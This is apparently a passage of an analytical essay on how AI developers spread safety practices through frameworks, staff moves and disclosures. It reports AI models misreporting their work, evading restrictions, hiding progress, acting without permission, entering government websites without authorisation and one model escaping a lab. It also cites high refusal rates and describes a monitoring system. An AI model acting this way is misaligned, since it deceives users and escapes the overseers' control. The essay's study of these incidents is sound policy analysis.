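A gap of this kind doesn't prove that companies fail to copy one another. The best of twelve scores will nearly always be above the middle one, and picking the best separately for each of 65 criteria widens the difference. It is more informative to look at where the gap is largest. Analysing the risks of advanced AI is hard and nobody does it well, so there is little to copy. Governance practices are easier to copy, since banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, but the median company scored zero, and seven of the twelve scored zero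 on internal audit. These companies could have copied a rival's arrangements without doing any research, but apparently they didn't want to, or at least didn't want to promise it in public.

All twelve did badly on some points. None scored above 25% for stating how much risk it would accept, and most had almost nothing on how they would find risks that nobody had thought of yet. (The scores are for what the documents promise, so a company's conduct could be better or worse.)

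The spread of the document and its outline is weaker evidence of cooperation than it looks, because a cooperator in the models gives up some of its own payoff, and a company gives up little by writing that it "may consider" a pause. Classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, are a better example of a costly practice spreading. Anthropic built classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it reports that some other companies now have something similar. It doesn't name them, and it has an interest in showing that safety practices have spread.

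### Did companies keep their promises?

Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories published a framework, which is the simplest test of a voluntary commitment in this field. Eight companies failed it, or six if one generously counts IBM and Samsung as passing.

Keeping the promises in a framework is harder, but at least two companies have done so at some disadvantage to themselves. Anthropic switched on its stricter tier of safeguards in May 2025. It says that when it cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, it acts as though the model has. OpenAI did much the same when it slowed its work on Astra in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not just at release, for any model that reaches the "critical" level. OpenAI could have waited for proof that Astra had reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*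 (2026) reports that it acted because it could not rule this out.

But a company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it before it is due. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments vaguer or weaker. Without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, an outsider can't easily tell whether a company is making a sensible correction or backing away from a commitment. Counting only broken promises would therefore make the industry look more reliable than it is.

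### Why did frameworks spread?

Anthropic attributes the spread of safety frameworks to imitation. It had hoped to start a "race to the top", and it counts OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as a success.

But governments were asking for much the same thing at the same time. AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, describes an update that OpenAI wrote in October 2023 for a British summit on AI safety. OpenAI was already developing its Preparedness Framework by then, and it presented the work as progress on voluntary commitments it had made in July, two months before Anthropic published its own policy. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, responded to the British government, or finished something it had begun in the summer, and the five months between July and December were enough time for all three.

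The summits look like the better explanation for the next nine companies. Eight signatories lack a proper framework, which leaves exactly twelve with one, so every company on METR's list signed the Seoul commitments. Adoption also stopped after the Paris deadline. If companies had mainly been copying one another, it would probably have continued, since later companies had more examples to copy and less work to do. However, a company willing to write a framework is also more willing to sign a promise to write one, so some of the nine might have published theirs anyway.

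There is little evidence that customer pressure has spread safety practices between developers. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that a technical lead will matter little if people and institutions don't trust the technology enough to adopt it. This gives developers a reason to be safe, or to appear safe, but it doesn't show that any customer has chosen a supplier because of its safety framework.

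Legal requirements came too late to explain why the first twelve developers published safety frameworks, except that developers could see some of the requirements coming. California passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework, in September 2025, six months after METR counted those twelve. New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. The European Union's AI Act dates from 2024, and developers can show that they comply with it by signing a Code of Practice and supplying a framework to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic says that the voluntary frameworks also helped to shape the laws.

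Law does explain some of the newer documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework whose stated purpose is to show how the company's practices fit the Californian and European rules (OpenAI, 2026). The first framework still covers practices that go beyond those rules. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

It is less clear how much the law adds to the content of developers' frameworks. Under SB 53, as Stelling and colleagues describe it, a developer faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though nobody yet knows exactly what would count as a violation. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so a million dollars is about twenty minutes of its revenue. The law also gives developers an incentive to keep their commitments vague, since a developer that promises to act "as appropriate" probably can't be caught breaking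 that promise.

The order of events can't show which of these causes mattered, because they all reached the same few companies within about two years and each would lead us to expect frameworks soon after September 2023. Telling them apart would require developers exposed to only one of them. SB 53 may provide some, because it applies only to large developers. If smaller developers that didn't sign the Seoul commitments begin to publish frameworks that no law requires, imitation would be the most likely reason.

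### Anthropic stops promising to pause alone

Under its original policy, Anthropic had to hold back any model that lacked the required safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment. Its new policy lists the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what other developers do and, separately, the measures it thinks the whole industry should take.

Anthropic gives three reasons. First, it became hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. This left Anthropic with a weak case to make to other companies and governments. Second, governments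 had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. Third, a single company might be unable to reach the higher tiers. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting models from theft by the most capable states. RAND describes that level of security as "currently not possible" and expects that achieving it will require help from national security agencies.

It considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher tiers to be easy to meet, but decided this would go against the policy's purpose.

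Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, showing that the stricter tier was feasible, and encouraging rivals and lawmakers. To keep some of that pressure on itself, it now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and publicly grades itself on them. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review these reports in some circumstances, but as of February none of its existing models required that review.

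One objection is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the developer, and Anthropic dropped its promise just as pausing was starting to do so. Stelling and colleagues had raised a milder version of this concern before the change. They warned in December 2025 that several companies were measuring acceptable risk against what their competitors did, which could lower standards across the industry. They also argued that outsiders can't judge whether safeguards are adequate without specific, binding commitments or independent oversight. A public roadmap can make commitments specific, but nobody can enforce it.

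However, GovAI's analysis found that Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place. The three reasons are not equally good. Blurred thresholds are a reason for caution, which Anthropic says it was already practising, and they don't obviously bear on what rivals do. Politics explains why help didn't come. Only the third reason bears directly on a promise to act alone. If nobody can yet build the required security, a developer that promises to pause until it has done so is promising to stop indefinitely while others continue. Some people would say that this was the point of the promise. Whether stopping would have made anyone safer depends on whether it would have changed what rivals or governments did, and there is no evidence either way because Anthropic never stopped.

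### OpenAI withholds a finished model

Seven months later, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, over safety concerns. None of its rivals had done this first. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, calls the decision a rare case of a major developer cancelling a release over safety.

By Zeff's account, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Liang (2026), in *你放假，AI在进化*, adds that in some tests the model tried to get round restrictions and hid its progress when the normal route was blocked. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had already paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing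 that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation.

The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. The company held its developer conference the day after the news broke, and Liang reports that it offered other products there instead, including Dots, an agent that keeps working while its user is offline, and GPT-6.1 Sol, a model that nearly matched Astra at coding and operating a computer for a fifth of the price. SoftBank went ahead with another $10 billion of investment that week. Some bank analysts thought the decision was commercially shrewd, since OpenAI's large corporate and government customers could sue or leave if an agent leaked their data. Zeff reports that OpenAI turned to the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

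Auton AI News' *This Week in AI* (2026) reports that a rival, Anthropic, released Claude 5.5 in the same week and cut the price of its Sonnet model by a third. This shows that a developer that delays a release risks falling behind its competitors. Calling Anthropic's release defection would be unfair, though, because the company had no reason to withhold its model over faults in another developer's.

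On 29 September, the day after OpenAI's announcement, the companies did act together on something else. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Its main terms are internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and the companies had already taken or promised some of the measures. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as an invitation to press ahead and self-police.

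Still, audit and board oversight are part of governance, where the frameworks lagged furthest behind the best of their peers. If the six signatories follow through, an agreement made in one afternoon will have spread practices that most developers had declined to copy from one another in two years.

### What would the spatial models have led one to expect?

The record fits the models well in one respect, which is that safety practices requiring little sacrifice have spread further than those requiring a lot. Publishing a framework requires little, so under the averaging rule a summit invitation or some good publicity might be enough reward. A promise to stop work while rivals continue requires a great deal, nobody was offering compensation for it, and the one company known for making it withdrew it. But this is fairly weak evidence for the models, because almost any theory in which companies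 look after themselves would predict the same pattern.

The models explain less well why companies copy each other, since players in them mostly copy successful players. In 2023 Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so if they copied its framework, they weren't copying commercial success. Such copying looks more like migration in Sadhukhan and colleagues' model, where cooperators arrive in a group whether or not they do well there, and competition then reduces their numbers. Anthropic's change of policy could be an example of that decline, although it is a single case and Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

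There is also slight evidence that American and Chinese developers form separate groups. Nine of the eleven American companies that signed in Seoul had published a framework by December 2025, but none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI) had. This pattern fits a migration rate close to zero between the two groups, with practices moving easily among American developers but hardly at all between them and Chinese ones. However, three companies is a very small sample, and Chinese developers answer to their own government's rules, so they may have safeguards without having published a framework. A reward that existed only in America, such as approval from the American press and lawmakers, would also produce this pattern without any migration.

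OpenAI's restraint is the hardest part to reconcile with the model. In the short race that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated, a developer facing an Unsafe rival earns 1.8 by playing Safe. If it plays Unsafe too, it earns 76.5 multiplied by its chance of avoiding a disaster. With those payoffs, it should hold back only if it thinks a disaster is at least about 98% likely. OpenAI is very unlikely to have thought the risk from GPT-6.1 Astra was that high.

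One explanation is that OpenAI never gave up the race. A developer in the spatial model plays the same way for the whole race, whereas OpenAI skipped one release, sold a cheaper model in the meantime and turned its attention to later ones. The other explanation is that the faults would have harmed OpenAI and its own customers first. An agent that misleads the people who pay for it is a bad product, so a company has reason to withhold it even if it doesn't care about the safety of its rivals or the public. If the second explanation is right, developers will keep withholding models that misbehave towards their users, but will be slower to withhold models that please their users and endanger someone else.

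## Does staff movement carry safety practices between developers?

A company can copy a published framework without hiring anyone who wrote it. Skills and habits are harder to copy, but staff take them along when they change jobs. This makes staff movement the most literal form of migration between developers.

A safety-minded researcher can join or stay at a developer she thinks is careless and try to change it, or she can keep away to avoid helping it build more powerful models. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes how trapped many safety researchers feel. If they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. In the physicists' model, a cooperator also raises the payoffs of the defectors she joins, but only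 her own loss would deter her from moving. Many AI researchers seem to worry more about strengthening careless developers than about their own loss.

### The case for leaving

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, addresses his former students and others in the field. He argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with releasing the next model. He rejects two common reasons for carrying on, that China must not get there first and that one's own company is the only one that would use the technology morally. He concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He is also recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit in Montreal. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, and he writes that it now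 lacks time and people.

Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. In his statement, which Revkin (2026) reproduces in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he said, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and so were "locked in a race to get there first". This is one man's account, but it counts against the hope that a company will hold back once enough worried people work there.

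Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so by leaving he withdrew work that made models more capable. Safety researchers do much less of that work, so the argument for them to leave is weaker.

David Robinson wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and quit after three and a half years, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He thinks AI companies need the rigour of a nuclear plant and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch leaves too little room for care. In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he says that releasing products and fixing the guardrails afterwards "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. If Robinson is right, a company can keep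 up a visible safety practice for years without becoming careful, and a new hire who brought such a practice from another developer might not change much.

### The case for joining or staying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk.

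He went anyway because he thought that working there, especially on Claude's character, might be the best way he could help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also thinks a leading developer can do some useful things better than outsiders can, such as studying the most advanced models, setting an example for rivals and giving credible warnings. He thinks these benefits outweigh Anthropic's contribution to the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He doesn't think his choice depends on that judgment, because one person's work can do good inside a company that does harm overall. He answers those who would rather stop AI development than make it safer by saying that a pause is largely meant to give safety research more time, so somebody should be doing that research.

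Carlsmith also considers a prisoner's dilemma argument that Anthropic should drop out, because it should act as it wants every developer to act. He replies that some competitors intend to push ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's example wouldn't change what they do.

In a footnote he adds that he is wary of counting on Anthropic to do good things at significant cost to its business. This is a large concession because expensive practices need someone inside the company to push for them, whereas cheap ones have spread between developers fairly easily.

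Readers of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* raised other objections on the forum LessWrong. One argued that a person who helps judge whether Claude is safe shouldn't stand to lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for now, partly because he could donate the money, but left the question open. One Anthropic employee who holds shares, speaking from personal experience only, reported feeling far more pressure from colleagues and a secure, prestigious job than from the shares. Another reader pointed out that many Anthropic employees seemed to share Carlsmith's fears, yet the company's lobbying didn't reflect them.

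Carlsmith chose the developer whose attitude to safety he trusted more. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, considers the opposite situation, a company in a hurry where only ten employees take seriously the risk that AI systems will pursue aims of their own. He thinks these ten could still gather evidence of danger, do research and introduce some safety measures that were cheap and barely inconvenienced anyone. But useful measures usually inconvenience somebody, and ten employees without their executives' support could hardly have imposed the costly monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August 2026.

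Still, one more safety researcher enlarges a team of ten by 10%, but a team of 200 by only 0.5%. The argument for changing a company from inside is therefore strongest at companies with small safety teams, which are the ones where safety-minded people least want to work.

In *The Siren Song of the Inside Game*, Douglas (2026) doubts that people weigh these arguments evenly. He thinks funding, status and the hope of a well-placed mentor draw safety researchers to the leading labs and make junior ones reluctant to criticise them. He has heard of people applying to safety fellowships mainly as a fast route to a lab job. His evidence is mostly impressions, but if he is right, the number of researchers who join is weak evidence of whether joining works.

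### Who moves where

The law does little to stop researchers from moving between developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, and California treats almost all non-compete agreements as void. An engineer there can leave one developer and immediately join a rival, but she can't take confidential documents or trade secrets with her.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, published the best-known figures on these moves in 2025. It estimated that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. The ratio for Google DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. Anthropic had kept 80% of the staff it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. These figures are more than a year old. They also cover engineers in general, so they don't show how many moved over safety and how many wanted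 shares in a fast-growing company.

The table shows the careers of the people already mentioned and of three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. The three described their careers in an open letter (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

| Person | Work | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon | Pretraining | OpenAI to Anthropic, then resigned |
| Korbak | Monitoring models' reasoning | Anthropic to OpenAI, then fired |
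| Wang | Arguments that a system is safe | UK AI Security Institute to OpenAI, then fired |
| Balesni | Tests for misaligned behaviour | Apollo Research to OpenAI, then fired |
| Benton | Safety research | Anthropic to METR, an outside evaluator |
| Carlsmith | Claude's character | Open Philanthropy, a funder, to Anthropic |
| Robinson | Launch safety reports | Resigned from OpenAI |

Only Coxon and Korbak moved between leading developers, and they went in opposite directions. People who explain their moves in public are an unusual group, so the table can't show how common each kind of move is.

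### Has a practice arrived with a person?

There is little evidence that a staff move has carried a safety practice from one developer to another. Showing this would require a practice that the newcomer had used before and the new employer lacked, and that the employer adopted soon after the newcomer arrived, with no published version to copy. None of the moves in the table clearly meets that test.

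Of the three who joined OpenAI, Jasmine Wang comes closest to having carried a safety practice there. She led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, and then co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. But she and her colleagues don't claim she brought the idea to OpenAI. All three had also started a position paper on monitoring models' written reasoning before they joined, and two of them worked on such monitoring at OpenAI. But the paper was a joint effort across the industry, so OpenAI could have taken up the idea without hiring any of them.

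Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic is a clearer case, in the other direction. He co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling AI smarter than people, resigned in May 2024, and announced that he would continue the same research at Anthropic. His research programme moved with him, but to a company that already had a reputation for safety, and OpenAI dissolved the team he had left.

A group of people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. If OpenAI copied the idea of a safety framework from Anthropic, the practice spread without any of its inventors returning to OpenAI.

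### How much can staff change without moving?

An ordinary employee rarely sets company policy, but the most sought-after researchers may be an exception. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that pay packages for a few have reached hundreds of millions of dollars and that scarcity gives these researchers enormous leverage. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Its president also dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised.

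OpenAI attributes its positions to what it sees in its own technology, while Curi's sources say executives were also adapting to a political backlash. Her examples concern lobbying and donations, so they don't show that staff can make a company accept slower training or a delayed launch.

A researcher who is hard to replace does more damage to a careless developer by leaving, but she also has more influence if she stays. Much of that influence comes from the possibility that she might leave, so she loses it once she does.

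A resignation can still affect those who remain. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, also wrote in support. Benton had already planned to explain his own departure, and did so that week because of Coxon. The resignation prompted others to speak openly within days, but there is no sign yet that it changed any safety practice.

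Staff at rival companies can also act together without changing jobs. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the petition for an international way to slow AI development, include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signatories. The three also worked closely with outside safety organisations, which they say was normal at OpenAI until they were dismissed. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information. The three fear that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If so, the firings will have removed a way for ideas to spread without anyone resigning.

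### Which migration model fits?

Staff movement is neither random nor compulsory, unlike migration in Sadhukhan and colleagues' model, so it is much closer to the models in which cooperators leave defectors. Kroumi's model is probably the closest, because its players live in separate groups. In that model, movement harms cooperation if cooperators mostly leave the groups that have the fewest cooperators. But Kroumi's migrants land in a random group, whereas researchers choose their next employer and often prefer like-minded colleagues. That makes the outcome of staff movement more like the one Ichinose and colleagues found when the temptation to defect was mild, where cooperators gathered together and could not reach the remaining defectors.

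Applied to AI, these models predict that careful staff will gather at a few developers, leaving the others less careful. In the models, gathering protects cooperators because they no longer play against defectors. AI researchers don't get that protection, because a company full of careful people still competes with the companies they left. Coxon's description of Anthropic is consistent with this.

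The models also treat a group's behaviour as the sum of its members' behaviour. But if a fifth of a company's staff want to pause, the company doesn't slow its work by a fifth. Its executives decide whether to pause, and they may give way only when enough valuable employees insist.

Gathering careful staff at one company could be useful. Suppose two companies of equal size each have 10% careful staff, and a company adopts a costly safety practice only once that share reaches 15%. Neither adopts it. If all the careful staff move to one company, their share there rises to about 18% and that company adopts the practice, while the other has nobody left to argue for it. But if the threshold were 8%, both companies would have adopted the practice before anyone moved, and the move would lead one of them to drop it. Carlsmith accepts that by joining Anthropic he adds to a concentration of safety-minded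 people that may already be too high. Whether it is too high depends partly on this threshold, which nobody has measured at any AI company.

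## What changes when developers can read and copy one another's disclosures?

AI developers also learn about one another from what each publishes about its safety work. Some of these disclosures describe a technique, such as a way to monitor models during training. Others state what the company promises to do. A few give evidence of what it has done.

A company can copy a technique that a rival has published without trusting the rival. It can also match a rival's promise, as Altman did when Amodei offered access for outside evaluators. But it has to know what the rival did before it can reward care or respond to carelessness.

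### Techniques spread without anyone moving

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains unusually direct evidence of copying. OpenAI credits its rivals in two footnotes, saying that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards are similar to those in Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for deciding which dangers to track.

A company that publishes a method can keep using it while any number of rivals use it too, whereas a company loses a careful engineer when she changes jobs.

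A developer that copies a published safeguard saves some research but still has to pay to run it. In August 2026, OpenAI described its new monitoring system in some detail, and a rival that copied the design would need to pay for the computing power it uses. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

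In the migration model, the average reward has to exceed the cost of cooperating. Disclosure lowers that cost, especially for safeguards that are hard to invent but cheap to run, such as a good test for a dangerous capability. It helps much less with monitoring that a developer has to pay for every day.

### When a rival's record can sustain cooperation

Players who respond to one another's conduct can sustain cooperation without clusters or outside rewards. In 2006, Martin Nowak gave simple conditions for two ways this can happen.

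In direct reciprocity, the same players meet repeatedly. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer c = 1 and is worth b = 3 to its rival, and after each round there is a probability w of another. A conditional cooperator cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two conditional cooperators earn 2 each per round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − w). A permanent defector who meets one of them earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore pays better if 2/(1 − w) > 3, which means that w has to be more than one third. In general, the condition is

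w > c/b

Reputation can do the same job when players rarely meet twice. Suppose each player has a probability q of knowing the other's record, and conditional cooperators help everyone except known defectors. A defector among them earns b(1 − q) on average and a conditional cooperator earns b − c, so cooperation pays better if

q > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, q must also be greater than one third. If every player had four neighbours, clustering would fail with these payoffs, because b/c would have to be above 4 and it is only 3.

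Cooperation can last under these conditions once it is common, but starting it is harder. A lone conditional cooperator among permanent defectors takes a loss in its first round with each of them and gets nothing back.

Direct reciprocity also depends on players finding out quickly what the others did. If a defection stays hidden for d rounds, the defector collects the benefit in all of them, and the condition becomes wᵈ > c/b. Suppose each round lasts a month and b is three times c. If the rival finds out at once, w, the chance that the game continues each month, has to be above one in three. If the rival takes six months to find out, w has to be above 83%. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, so a six-month delay is realistic.

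A game that might end with the next model is a bad setting for reciprocity. Conditional play failed in Han and colleagues' short race for this reason. Reciprocity has a better chance if developers expect many more rounds in which falling slightly behind is not fatal. (Volunteers did respond to their neighbours' last moves, but those who had just defected hardly did.)

### Why mutual conditions can leave everyone waiting

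Suppose five developers each promise to adopt a safeguard once the other four have done so. They all keep their promises if all five adopt it, but also if nobody does. Publishing the promises lets each developer see that the others are willing, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to go first.

Developers could solve this by signing a commitment that binds no one until a set number of them have signed. Some treaties work this way. The Paris climate agreement, for example, took effect only after at least 55 countries, responsible for at least 55% of emissions, had joined.

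The choice of threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose the safeguard costs each developer 1 and is worth 0.75 to each of the other four.

| Developers that adopt it | Payoff to each adopter | Payoff to each non-adopter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −0.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

With a threshold of three, signing can't leave a developer worse off than if nobody had adopted the safeguard. But once three have signed, the other two do better by staying out, so each developer hopes to be one of those two. With a threshold of five, nobody can benefit by staying out, because a single refusal cancels the agreement and leaves everyone with 0. That gives all five a reason to sign, but it also lets one developer block a safeguard that would have benefited the other four.

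Such an agreement needs someone to collect the signatures and check that the signatories comply. Developers may be wary of organising it themselves, since they already face an antitrust suit over an alleged agreement to slow down. A government could do it instead. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports pacing development through collective action by the leading labs, with governments helping with monitoring and coordination. OpenAI said it would make specific proposals later.

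### Anthropic's promises about its rivals

When Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone, it added commitments that depend on its rivals. Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if necessary, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
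| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, if necessary, until it has done so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

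A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. In November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

The commitments don't cover the situation that worries people most, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic makes no promise to delay in that case, because it has no clear lead and its competitors don't all have strong safeguards. A single careless competitor therefore releases it from its promise to match the careful ones, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments don't cover.

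The commitments would work much better if every developer adopted them and one was clearly ahead. The leader would have to contain the risk first. Each follower about to build a highly capable model would then face only competitors with strong safeguards, so it would have to match those safeguards. The leader would still be bound after losing its lead. In a close race, however, the commitments would not require any developer to contain the risk first.

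Uncertainty also weakens the commitments. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies. In the first two situations, it is free to go ahead if evidence is missing, whereas conditional cooperators in Nowak's reputation model help anyone whose record they don't know. Anthropic's approach is harder to exploit. With b = 3 and c = 1, players who help only those they know to be conditional cooperators earn 2q each on average, and a defector gets nothing from them however small q is. But if they know only one record in five (q = 0.2), they earn 0.4 instead of the 2 they would earn if they knew every record.

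### OpenAI's permission to relax

OpenAI's competitor clause works in the opposite direction, because it allows the company to relax its safeguards. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says it could adjust its safeguards in a given area if another developer builds or releases a model that has dangerous capabilities in that area and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened. It would also have to judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

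The clause drew immediate criticism, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune quoted OpenAI's sentence saying that it "may adjust" its requirements. That sentence sounds worse without the conditions, which come in the next sentence of OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

Still, the conditions may not prevent a gradual decline. If every developer had such a clause, one careless company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its own level. Each might correctly judge that its own small change added little to the risk the careless company had already created, but the changes could add up. Relaxing safeguards is also poorly suited to discouraging carelessness, since much of the harm would fall on the public rather than on the careless company.

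Anthropic's policy similarly allows it to justify a risky model partly by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose. If it does so when the risk across the industry is high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public. If the argument is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve.

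The clause that permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards probably still stands, although the company is rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the framework to classify Astra as its first model with a critical level of hacking ability. The rewrite is an opportunity to replace the permission with a promise to match other developers' better safeguards.

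### How much can outsiders see?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests directly on the other's released models, and in August they published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with harmful requests more readily than its own models did, while o3 mostly behaved well. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, so they gave fewer wrong answers.

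The exercise showed each company how the other's products behaved, but it couldn't show how the other company trained its models, protected them from theft, or decided when to release them. A company might have excellent products and still be careless in its laboratories, and the Hugging Face break-in started inside a laboratory. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's rivals could not have learned this by testing released models.

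An outside reviewer can see more without passing one company's secrets to another. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, it omits no further redacted information important to its conclusions. A reviewer that examines all the main rivals comes close to what the reputation model requires, because each company can learn something about the others' records without inspecting them itself.

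The reviews of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, show the value and limits of this approach. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it but did neither, and they kept all their conclusions.

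They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to good safeguards. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. A rival that read only the public report would therefore have thought too highly of Anthropic's conduct.

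METR had much more access for its next review. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. At the same time, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for that assessment, because the evidence could help other developers move faster.

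The evidence that best shows how a developer manages its most advanced research may also show its rivals how to do that research. This would make reciprocity hard even if every company were honest. A reviewer can vouch for evidence it can't publish, but rivals then have to trust the reviewer.

Preparing for a review can reveal incidents that a developer overlooked. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real systems. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while gathering material for METR, the company discovered a set of transcripts it had missed and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

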